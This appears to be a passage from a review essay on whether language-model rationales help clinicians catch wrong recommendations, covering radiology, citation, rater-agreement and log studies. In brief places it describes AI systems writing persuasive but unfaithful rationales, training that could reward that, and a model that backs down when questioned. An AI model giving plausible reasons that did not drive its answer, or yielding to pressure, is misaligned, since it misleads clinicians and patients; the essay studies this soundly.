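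The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 worked without a language model, and the other three received GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in different formats. A second group of 24 received the "standard output", a single diagnosis with no explanation, a very brief explanation or a paraphrase of the case. A group of 30 received a differential diagnosis, here five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The remaining 23 radiologists received a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

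| | Standard output | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no support, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
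| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who received the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). A radiologist "followed" GPT-4 if their diagnosis matched its diagnosis. The radiologists answered each case only once, so those who would have reached the same diagnosis unaided also count as having followed it, and uptake and resistance as defined above cannot be calculated from this trial.

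Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. The comparison with the list of five diagnoses makes this plausible, but the comparison with the standard output does not support it. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations 80.0% of the time when they read the list and 30.4% when they read the reasoning, which averaged 189 words. The rate was almost the same, 30.6%, when they read the standard output, which had 63 words and little or no reasoning.

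These percentages come from only 20 cases. At 80% accuracy, GPT-4 gave the reasoning group four wrong diagnoses, compared with five for the standard group, while the top diagnosis on the lists was wrong in seven cases. The groups therefore received wrong advice on partly different patients, and the lists may have contained some especially tempting errors.

The reasoning seems to have made more difference when GPT-4's diagnosis was right. Radiologists in both groups followed a right diagnosis about equally often when its explanation was also right, but when the explanation was wrong, 94.0% followed the diagnosis in the reasoning group, compared with 81.2% in the standard-output group. If radiologists had been judging the diagnosis by the quality of the reasoning, one would expect flawed reasoning to make them less likely to follow it.

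GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned, which explains part of the 7.2 points. It got one more case out of 20 right, which affects 5% of the decisions. Radiologists gave the right diagnosis about 90% of the time when the advice was right and at most about 70% of the time when it was wrong, since around 30% followed the wrong advice. The extra correct case could therefore account for 1 to 4.5 points.

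The researchers tried to allow for this in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right, the reasoning group was still ahead. But when they kept only cases in which correctness was the same in every group, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard output, and reasoning had no significant advantage. As they point out, this restriction also removes cases in which the support made a larger difference. They also controlled for decision time and for the length of the outputs and answers, which reduced the gap between reasoning and standard output to 2.5 points. Controlling for length may be too strict, because a step-by-step explanation is bound to be longer than a bare diagnosis.

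The trial is good evidence that asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning improved these radiologists' diagnoses, but weak evidence that the reasoning helped them catch errors. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so anything that made the radiologists agree with it more often would probably have raised their scores.

### Reasons for the same advice

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to keep the advice the same and add or remove the explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), before language models were common in clinics. They randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to receive a model's predictions with or without heat maps of the kind Ghassemi and her colleagues had criticised. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic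 obstructive lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models the team had deliberately biased, for example to give a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
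|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the heat maps, clinicians regained only about 2.3 of the points they had lost because of the biased models (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped somewhat or not at all, but they clearly did not undo the harm.

This result is discouraging for faithful explanations too, because the heat maps showed signs of the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient without pneumonia whose heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour says in the same piece that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. The error would be much easier to catch in a sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80".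 However, the experiments with planted hints suggest that a language model might well cite a plausible finding from the X-ray instead.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with written explanations. Each of 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, judged 80 chest X-rays, all shown with a suggested finding. One set of 20 images had no explanation, one had a heat map, one had a written explanation, and one had both. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the suggestion was right.

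Written explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. The match between the quality of the explanation and the quality of the advice mattered most. In one case, the system wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, and its poor explanation helped clinicians spot the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung but gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly, and clinicians tended to agree with the suggestion. Poor explanations of correct suggestions led clinicians to doubt them.

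A grounded reason can therefore be dangerous when it accompanies a wrong recommendation, as the true potassium reading would be if the woman's potassium tablets were the real problem. The explanations in this experiment came from a small model trained on radiology reports, and current language models write more fluently. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Umerenkov and colleagues found a similar effect, in which explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more with the suggested diagnoses even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

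### Added reasoning and persuasive wording

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, separated a model's diagnoses from its reasoning by showing physicians the diagnoses first. At a large Chinese hospital, 28 physicians, from recent residency graduates to consultant haematologists, each diagnosed five real cases of rare blood disease. They first gave a diagnosis from the admission record. They then received ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 and answered again. Finally, they read the model's analysis and chain of thought and gave a third answer.

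Physicians' scores rose significantly after they saw the list of diagnoses, mainly among those who did not specialise in blood disease, but did not rise significantly again after they read the reasoning. Most of the benefit thus came from reminding physicians of diseases they had not considered, which a list can do without giving reasons.

Yu and colleagues call a list of diagnoses "biased" if it omits the correct one. The odds that a physician's answer failed to improve were about 46 times as high after a biased list as after one that contained the correct diagnosis. After physicians saw the reasoning, the odds were about 54 times as high. The researchers conclude that reasoning could not remedy the harm from biased lists.

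The reasoning certainly didn't help physicians find the correct diagnosis when the list omitted it, but these ratios exaggerate what the study can show about harm. Their confidence intervals run from about 6 to 5,868 and from about 7 to 6,921. More importantly, the outcome combines physicians who got worse with those who stayed the same. A list without the correct diagnosis gives physicians little help in finding it, so few would be expected to improve even if nobody were misled. Counting the correct answers that physicians abandoned would have directly measured their resistance to wrong suggestions.

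The wording of an explanation may mislead people even when its conclusion is right. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience. They answered US medical licensing exam questions, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% over 939 responses, but participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of responses, averaged across the models.

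Analyses from the better models mostly led to more helpful changes and fewer harmful ones. GPT-5.1's analyses led to helpful changes in 25.6% of responses and harmful changes in 2.4%. The figures were 20.0% and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 15.1% and 6.6% for the worst of the small models. Participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right. In 19 cases, a participant moved to a wrong answer after reading an analysis that reached the right one.

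One question concerned a patient who had earwax but reported hearing well. The participant first answered correctly, then switched to a wrong answer because the model wrote that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. The remark was accurate, but it made that possibility seem more important than it was. A rationale field could easily have the same effect.

Cheng and colleagues attribute many of the changes to known biases, above all deference to the AI as an authority, which they found in 58.9% of the explanations they coded. But participants wrote these explanations after learning the correct answers, so hindsight may have shaped them. Like the shoppers who chose stockings, participants may also not know why they changed their minds. The experiment had no group that received the models' answers without the analyses, so it shows that reading an analysis sometimes does harm,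 but not that the wording did more harm than the answer alone would have.

The researchers tried to isolate the effect of wording by using language models as simulated readers. When every tested model had to express the same information, the simulated readers prompted to show human biases did about as well as the rational ones with text from the larger models, but worse with text from the smallest. Simulated readers are a poor substitute for doctors, so this result is at most a reason to repeat the test with people.

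### Advice with sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most relevant to the evidence base field, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports on skin disease and answers with links to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, physicians first answered alone, then received CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original answer.

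Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Since they answered before and after the advice, the study gives both uptake and resistance:

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake of correct advice | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 64.3% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 64.6% |

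When physicians thought a source supported CORA, they accepted more good advice and gave in to bad advice much more often. They abandoned 23 right answers, 17 of them after wrong advice, so they must have abandoned the other six after correct advice, as sometimes happened in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

The citations contained useful information, so the second row doesn't mean that the physicians should have ignored them. In the 219 decisions where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed supportive and 67% of the time otherwise. The physicians rejected CORA's correct advice 61 times and gave in to its wrong advice 17 times, so they made more mistakes by trusting it too little than by trusting it too much. One kind of mistake may be more serious than the other in a clinic, which these counts don't measure.

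The study cannot show that the citations caused the change in behaviour, because the researchers did not vary them at random and no group received CORA's answers without them. Physicians rated the passages after reading the answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more inclined to call the passages supportive. The resistance figures also come from only 48 decisions. But Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment with non-experts in which even randomly selected citations raised trust in a model's answers, which suggests that at least part of the effect comes from the mere presence of a source.

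### The cost of checking

These results may be mixed because reasons often don't save the reader any work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, they will often accept the advice unchecked. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

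The lisinopril system illustrates the difference. In the imaginary validation study, 80 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and doctors would find 50 of them by comparing the observation field with the chart. If each comparison takes 20 seconds, that is about seven minutes per error found. Assessing every patient from scratch might reveal all 80 errors, but at ten minutes per patient it would take about two hours per error. A busy doctor might reasonably check the field against the chart but not reassess every patient.

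The researchers tested their argument in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without an explanation. On harder ones, explanations reduced overreliance, since following a marked path is much easier than finding one. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right, which suggests that overreliance is partly a choice.

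*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further and argues that an explanation improves a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper treats faithfulness as much less important for this purpose. A faithful explanation may be useless if it doesn't help the reader confirm the answer, while an unfaithful one that does can be enough.

Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 earlier comparisons. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so the table is not an independent test.

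They also expect that explanations in medicine will rarely make a recommendation easy to verify. One reason may be that the reader has to compare the recommendation with its alternatives. If the maze had three exits and the question were which is nearest, a path to one exit wouldn't be enough, because the reader would need the shortest path to each. Similarly, a good rationale for withholding lisinopril doesn't show that halving the dose would be worse.

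The argument fits several of the clinical results. Confirming a rare blood disease often requires a biopsy or a special test, so reading more reasoning could not settle the diagnosis for the physicians in the Chinese study. To check GPT-4's reasoning, a radiologist still has to examine the scan, which is most of the work of making a diagnosis. This is consistent with the finding that the reasoning did not lead radiologists to reject more wrong diagnoses than the standard output did.

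Clinicians with enough expertise can check a recommendation easily without an explanation. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of breast scans with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk and a statement interpreting it. When the estimate was wrong, the junior trainees' accuracy in choosing what to do next fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while the senior trainees' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The seniors could judge the report for themselves, and their confidence in the AI dropped sharply when its estimate was wrong. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had ten trainees and the cases were invented, but the gap between the groups is large.

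The citation study is harder to reconcile with the argument. The researchers left out questions with more than five cited passages, and software highlighted the relevant sentences, so checking should have been fairly easy. Yet physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which a source seemed to support a wrong one. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. The misleading explanations in Kayser and colleagues' study had a similar fault, since most of their content was true. Making reasons easy to check is therefore not enough, because a relevant source or an accurate observation may pass the check just as often when the advice is wrong.

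Some readers, such as a doctor working far outside their specialty, cannot check the answer at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, created this situation by having 125 high school graduates judge a model's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. The last column is calculated from their reported accuracy figures.

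| Shown with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative. That is a little harsh, because acceptance rose by about 14 points for right answers and 5 points for wrong ones. But only explanations that argued both for and against an answer clearly improved results for both right and wrong answers, and a rationale field normally contains just the argument for the recommendation. With 25 people in each group, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, and nobody has shown that doctors would respond in the same way.

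Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, rather than to improve the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls these methods "cognitive forcing". Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such methods led people to accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones, and overall performance was no better than without an AI. A form that makes the doctor confirm every field before signing could have the same drawback.

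Few of the clinical experiments were designed to measure how much work it takes to check a model's output. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, review a trial of 92 physicians in which access to GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. They note that the physicians may have spent the extra time on useful thought or on the added work of checking the output. At two minutes each, 30 recommendations on a ward would take an hour to review.

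### Testing the four fields

No published trial appears to have tested the observation, rationale, expected outcome and evidence base fields separately. The step-by-step reasoning in the radiology trial combined findings with the argument linking them to a diagnosis. The citations in the skin disease study resemble an evidence base field, but every physician received them. None of the experiments included a prediction of what would happen to the patient if the clinician followed the advice.

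Most of the experiments also gave clinicians very little material to check. The radiology cases had an average of 55 words of text, plus the images, so no one could search a long chart for a finding that the model had left out or misreported. Comparing the observation field with the chart is one of the easiest checks with a real record, but these experiments mostly left it untested. They may therefore underestimate the benefit of an observation field. They may also overestimate how carefully clinicians read in practice, because a doctor on a busy ward has more to do than a volunteer reviewing 20 cases.

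A better trial would give every doctor the same recommendations and full charts, and would include or omit each field at random. Four fields would give 16 versions of the form. Each doctor would record a decision before and after the advice, so the researchers could calculate uptake and resistance for each field. The wrong recommendations should come with reasons written by a model, since reasons that researchers invent may be easier to recognize as wrong.

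Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Chanda and colleagues had 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. If a field raised resistance from 65% to 75%, researchers would need about 325 such decisions with the field and 325 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. They would need still more to allow for each doctor making several decisions.

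## Ratings, interviews and records of use

A trial of that size would be expensive. Researchers can spend much less by having a few experts score a system's reasons, asking clinicians how they use such systems, or studying the logs of a system already in use. These methods can show whether the reasons seem sound and whether people want them, but they reveal little about what produced the recommendation.

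### What the experts scored

Lu and colleagues had three critical care physicians review 20 of their system's recommendations on breathing support. The team deliberately included challenging cases, such as some where the language model and RepFlow-CFR disagreed. The physicians answered mostly yes-or-no questions about each recommendation and its explanation. They found correct reasoning in 19 cases and incorrect reasoning in four, so at least three outputs contained both. The team asked about correct and incorrect content separately because language models often mix the two, which a single overall score would have hidden.

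The physicians thought the errors in two cases could lead to severe harm or death. The error counts are hard to reconcile, because the paper reports errors in 11 explanations, but the three with incorrect content and the six with omissions make at most nine.

Some of the physicians' objections concerned facts the guideline summary did not cover. The physicians named vomiting blood, confusion and right-sided heart failure as possible reasons to avoid a ventilation mask, and the model had not identified them. The team had chosen to leave many such warnings to a bedside check.

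Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) used a numerical scale in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*. They studied 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent to a hospital for an opinion on whether they could manage their own affairs. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each received a case summary and the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code, chose one of five outcomes ranging from no guardianship to full guardianship, and wrote a short justification. The researchers compared these choices with the recommendations of a board of three medical specialists.

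Two forensic medicine specialists scored the justifications without knowing which model had written them. They awarded up to two points each for fit with the applicable article, considering the least restrictive option, and acknowledging uncertainty or missing information. The average was 4.8 out of 6, and 84.2% scored at least 4, which the researchers had defined as adequate. The paper is unclear about whether these scores cover all 234 cases or a subsample of 60.

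The models did much worse on one group of cases than these scores suggest. Article 408 allows people who cannot manage their affairs because of old age, disability or serious illness to ask for a guardian. The board recommended this for 27 people. The models made the same recommendation in only about 30% of these cases, and their most common mistake was to recommend full guardianship under Article 405. The case summaries also did not mention whether the person had asked for a guardian, which was a decisive fact. A careful justification would have pointed out this gap and should have earned the points for missing information.

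Aydogan and colleagues do not report scores separately for right and wrong recommendations. About 16% of the justifications scored below adequate, and Gemini, the most accurate model, disagreed with the board in about 14% of cases, but these may or may not be the same cases. A safety check for full guardianship recommendations without a clear justification, and for outputs that ignored less restrictive options, flagged only four of 702 outputs. The models often recommended full guardianship in Article 408 cases, so their justifications for excessive restrictions were apparently good enough to pass.

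### Physicians and laypeople

Besides their redaction and hint tests, Afolabi and colleagues had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 30 questions from the online forum r/AskDocs. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the average ratings on seven of the eight scales. Higher ratings are better on every scale except potential harm.

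| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

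Laypeople trusted the three models about equally, although the physicians found clear differences in accuracy and completeness. In the lay ratings of actionability, however, the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini was larger than the gap in the physicians' accuracy ratings. The researchers say the lay ratings differed little between models, which is true of trust but not of actionability.

The researchers also compared the two groups' ratings answer by answer. For ChatGPT, laypeople's trust had almost no correlation with the physicians' ratings of accuracy (0.03) but a moderate one with their ratings of logical consistency (0.50). This would fit laypeople trusting an orderly argument whether or not its facts are right, but the other models do not show the same pattern. For Gemini, trust correlated with both accuracy (0.47) and consistency (0.45), and for Claude with neither. With only 30 answers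 per model and 45 correlations in all, a few would probably look significant by chance.

### How far the raters agreed

Both numerical studies measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the texts, as opposed to differences between raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The published figures apply to the average score of the whole panel, which is more reliable than any one member's score. If ICCₖ is the figure for a panel of k raters, the figure for a single rater is

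ICC₁ = ICCₖ / (k − (k − 1) ICCₖ).

The last column below comes from this formula.

| Raters | Number | ICC of the average score | ICC of a single rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic specialists (Aydogan and colleagues) | 2 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Physicians (Afolabi and colleagues) | 5 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Laypeople (Afolabi and colleagues) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

One physician's rating of a chatbot answer was a poor predictor of another's. The forensic specialists agreed with each other much more, perhaps because they compared each justification with the text of a law and awarded points for specific features.

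Lu and colleagues report no such statistic. Individually, their three physicians agreed with 17, 14 and 15 of the 20 recommendations, so the first two must have differed on at least three cases. The percentage of matching answers would not be a good substitute for the missing statistic. Suppose two reviewers each mark 95% of recommendations as consistent with the guidelines, but choose which ones at random. They will still agree 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

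κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For these two reviewers, κ is zero.

Correcting for chance agreement matters even more when developers use language models as raters to save money. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* cites an audit of 21 such models in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points.

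### Why a high score does not show faithfulness

The invented lisinopril record reads the same whether the model relied on the potassium or copied the ward-round plan, so a reviewer has no basis for scoring the two cases differently. More reviewers, or more expert ones, do not help. Even perfect agreement would show only that the rationale was plausible and, if the reviewers checked the chart and the guideline, grounded.

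Scoring may even favour unfaithful reasons. If the model copied the plan from the ward-round note, a faithful rationale would be "The plan in the ward-round note is to hold lisinopril." A specialist grading clinical reasoning would probably give this a low mark and give a high mark to a paragraph about potassium excretion. Training the model to earn better marks could therefore make its rationales more convincing but less faithful.

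Afolabi and colleagues describe their physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but none of the rating scales measures what produced an answer. The physicians also rated different texts from those used in the redaction and hint tests. The researchers had asked for concise answers to the forum questions, without unnecessary details, so the physicians were not rating the reasoning steps whose influence the redactions had tested.

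Instruments for rating clinical reasoning commonly lack a faithfulness scale. *A rubric landscape*, revised in October 2026, compares existing instruments on six aspects: summarising the patient's problem, following changes over time, handling altered facts, choosing diagnoses and treatments, expressing uncertainty, and faithfulness. It finds at least one dedicated scoring tool or benchmark for each of the first five, although several are narrow. The only faithfulness test it finds in medicine is Afolabi and colleagues' redaction test, which is an experiment on the model rather than a rubric for scoring text.

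Revised-IDEA, which medical educators use to score the reasoning in doctors' admission notes, has a reported intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.84. As with other teaching tools, its use assumes that the written explanation is a meaningful account of the writer's thinking. MedR-Bench compares models' reasoning on 1,453 cases with reference reasoning from published case reports. A close match shows that the model wrote what an expert might write, but the written steps may have had no effect on its answer.

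The survey probably undercounts the relevant experiments. A single reviewer screened the sources without keeping a complete search log, and the deletion tests by Bolla and colleagues and the edits by Xu and colleagues also count. Those studies still support the survey's main argument that reviewers can use a checklist to verify what a rationale states, but not why the model stated it, because they too had to change something and run the model again.

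### What clinicians want and how they check

Clinicians may not be looking for an account of how the model works. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a system's output within their existing work, while the experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also learned about systems by experimenting with them, and reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty and errors.

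The interviews covered AI decision support in general, so they are only indirect evidence about rationale fields. They suggest that clinicians would value a field stating the expected outcome or a clear next step more than a description of the model. Faithful reasons would still matter for predicting when the system will fail.

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in south-west Germany. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service. They used it mainly to suggest possible diagnoses. The table lists how they checked its output and what each check could reveal.

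| Check | Trainees who described it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with guidelines or standard references | 12 | Advice that conflicts with accepted practice |
| Rely on their own medical knowledge | 9 | Errors that the doctor knows enough to recognise |
| Open the sources that the model cites | 6 | False or irrelevant citations |
| Question the model | 6 | Contradictions between its answers |

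These numbers are counts of trainees who brought up a method in conversation, so they don't estimate how often trainees use it. Trainees may also check less on a busy afternoon than they remember doing when interviewed.

Questioning the model is the weakest of these checks because the model may back down, as GPT-4o nearly always did in Lopez and colleagues' experiment. None of the four checks tests whether the stated reason influenced the answer.

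Nine trainees used AI to confirm a judgement they had already formed, and nine described the false security AI can create. One warned that a leading question could make the model confirm what the doctor already believed. Twelve had encountered invented or contradictory information, often false references. Even so, three said that an AI answer had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. One said that when the answers are already very elaborate, "you tend to rely on it".

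### Eleven months of hospital logs

Logs can help to show whether people do what they tell interviewers they do. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users of Scout, a system at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. Scout answers questions about one patient's record and attaches citations to its claims. Selecting a citation opens an "evidence card" with the original note or result. Scout's developers did not design it to diagnose or recommend treatment, but in 14.7% of tasks users asked for a calculation, risk assessment, recommendation or other judgement.

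A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, classified the users' prompts. One of its codes recorded whether a prompt explicitly asked for a reason, explanation, justification or supporting basis. Yeh and colleagues publish the rule for this code but not how many prompts met it. They do report that 15.6% of tasks told Scout to keep to the supplied evidence or not to make things up, and that 15.1% told it what to do if information was missing, so some users were evidently worried about unsupported answers.

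The missing rate would be hard to interpret even if it were available. Scout's answers already come with citations, so users may see no need to ask for support. Saved prompts account for 19% of tasks, and a request for a reason in a popular saved prompt would count every time someone ran it. The researchers also did not measure the classifier's accuracy. Above all, a user who asks for a reason may not read it.

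Of the users who could be followed for six months, 45.9% used Scout in the sixth month. In a separate survey, 100 users rated its quality 4 out of 5 on average, and some reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient on chart review. They might save that time by checking citations efficiently or by not checking them at all. The number of times users opened an evidence card would be more useful than these figures, but the paper does not report it.

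Scout's safety rules depend on users checking its output. Staff had saved 752 prompts for reuse and run them 15,322 times, but only two of the prompts had completed approval for use across the health system. When only one person uses a prompt, the rules require that person to validate every output. The study has no data on how often users did this.

An error from April 2026 shows how demanding this validation can be. Clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how hospital staff record doses could spot the mistake. Even with a citation to the right note, a reader would have had to redo the sum to catch it. The team then told the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses. No incorrect output from this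 test entered a patient's chart.

### Data that are still missing

Lu and colleagues studied clinical outcomes, which Yeh and colleagues did not, using the records of 1,261 stays in intensive care. Among patients for whom their language model recommended high-flow oxygen, 46 of the 188 who had received it later needed intubation (24.5%), compared with nine of the 17 who had received mask ventilation (52.9%). Doctors had treated all these patients without seeing the model's recommendations or explanations, so the comparison provides no evidence about the effect of the explanations. It is weak evidence about the recommendations, because doctors may have chosen mask ventilation for the sicker patients. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other factors, the odds ratio for intubation was 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.01, so the difference could also be due to chance.

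Aydogan and colleagues come closer to recording what reviewers do with a rationale. In their 60-case subsample, two specialists revised their initial recommendation in 13.3% of reviews without AI and 6.7% of reviews with it. The researchers cautiously interpret this as a sign of greater consistency. But the specialists always reviewed the cases without AI first, so they may have revised less the second time because they had already thought about the cases. A persuasive justification could also have discouraged them from reconsidering.

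None of these three studies reports how often clinicians opened, edited or overrode a rationale during patient care, or links these actions to patient outcomes. A count of opened rationales would also not show how many were for wrong recommendations. Suppose the lisinopril system makes 1,000 recommendations, 80 of them wrong, and doctors open the rationale for 300. If they choose at random, they will open the rationales for about 24 of the wrong recommendations. If they open rationales mainly when something seems odd, they might open 60 of these. The opening rate is 30% in both cases.

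A useful log would record the doctor's decision before and after opening the rationale, and an independent reviewer's verdict on the recommendation. To learn whether rationales improve patients' outcomes, the hospital would also have to show or hide the rationales at random, since doctors might otherwise open them mostly for difficult cases.

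## Systems built to tie the reason to the recommendation

Some developers have tried to build systems that connect the rationale to the recommendation, either by changing how they train the model or by moving part of the decision outside it. Better logs would show how doctors use a rationale but would not create that connection.

### Training a model on reasons

Hasan and colleagues trained small language models on notes from Alberta's telephone health line to choose among 12 levels of care and explain the choice. Their method, Reason2Decide, addresses exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. A model is ordinarily trained to explain the correct level of care for each note, but in use it has to explain the level it predicted, which may be wrong. One comparison model recommended that an infant with gasping episodes see a doctor within 24 hours, but wrote in its rationale that the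 episodes required immediate evaluation.

Reason2Decide first trains the model to write a rationale from the note alone. It then trains the same model to predict labels and write rationales together, with a label in the prompt for each rationale. Through scheduled sampling, the model's own predictions gradually replace the correct labels in these prompts. Let y* be the correct label, ŷ the model's prediction and π the probability of using the prediction. The prompt contains

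ŷ with probability π, and y* with probability 1 − π.

For the first 5% of training π is zero. It then rises steadily, reaches 0.9 about 59% of the way through, and stays there.

The largest version of Reason2Decide, with 800 million parameters, had a macro F1 score of 60.6 out of 100. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each level of care, then averages the results across levels. The same model trained only on labels scored 56.9, and the much larger Qwen3-32B, with no training on these notes, scored 28.0. Another language model rated how well each rationale justified the predicted level of care, on a scale of 1 to 5. Reason2Decide averaged 4.43, and the best alternative of the same size averaged 4.19.

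A rationale can agree with its recommendation without being faithful, as when the invented system copied the ward-round plan. Reason2Decide also predicts the label before it writes the rationale, so the rationale can't influence the recommendation it accompanies. Training on rationales did improve later recommendations, since leaving out the first stage lowered the mid-sized version's macro F1 from 59.9 to 58.3. But that effect is on the model as a whole, so it does not show that the rationale for a particular caller identifies what drove the output. Hasan and colleagues did not edit the findings in the notes to test whether the predicted level of care would change.

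For the main experiments, a language model wrote the training rationales after receiving the nurses' decisions. The system therefore learned to imitate plausible justifications for those decisions, which may differ from the nurses' own reasons.

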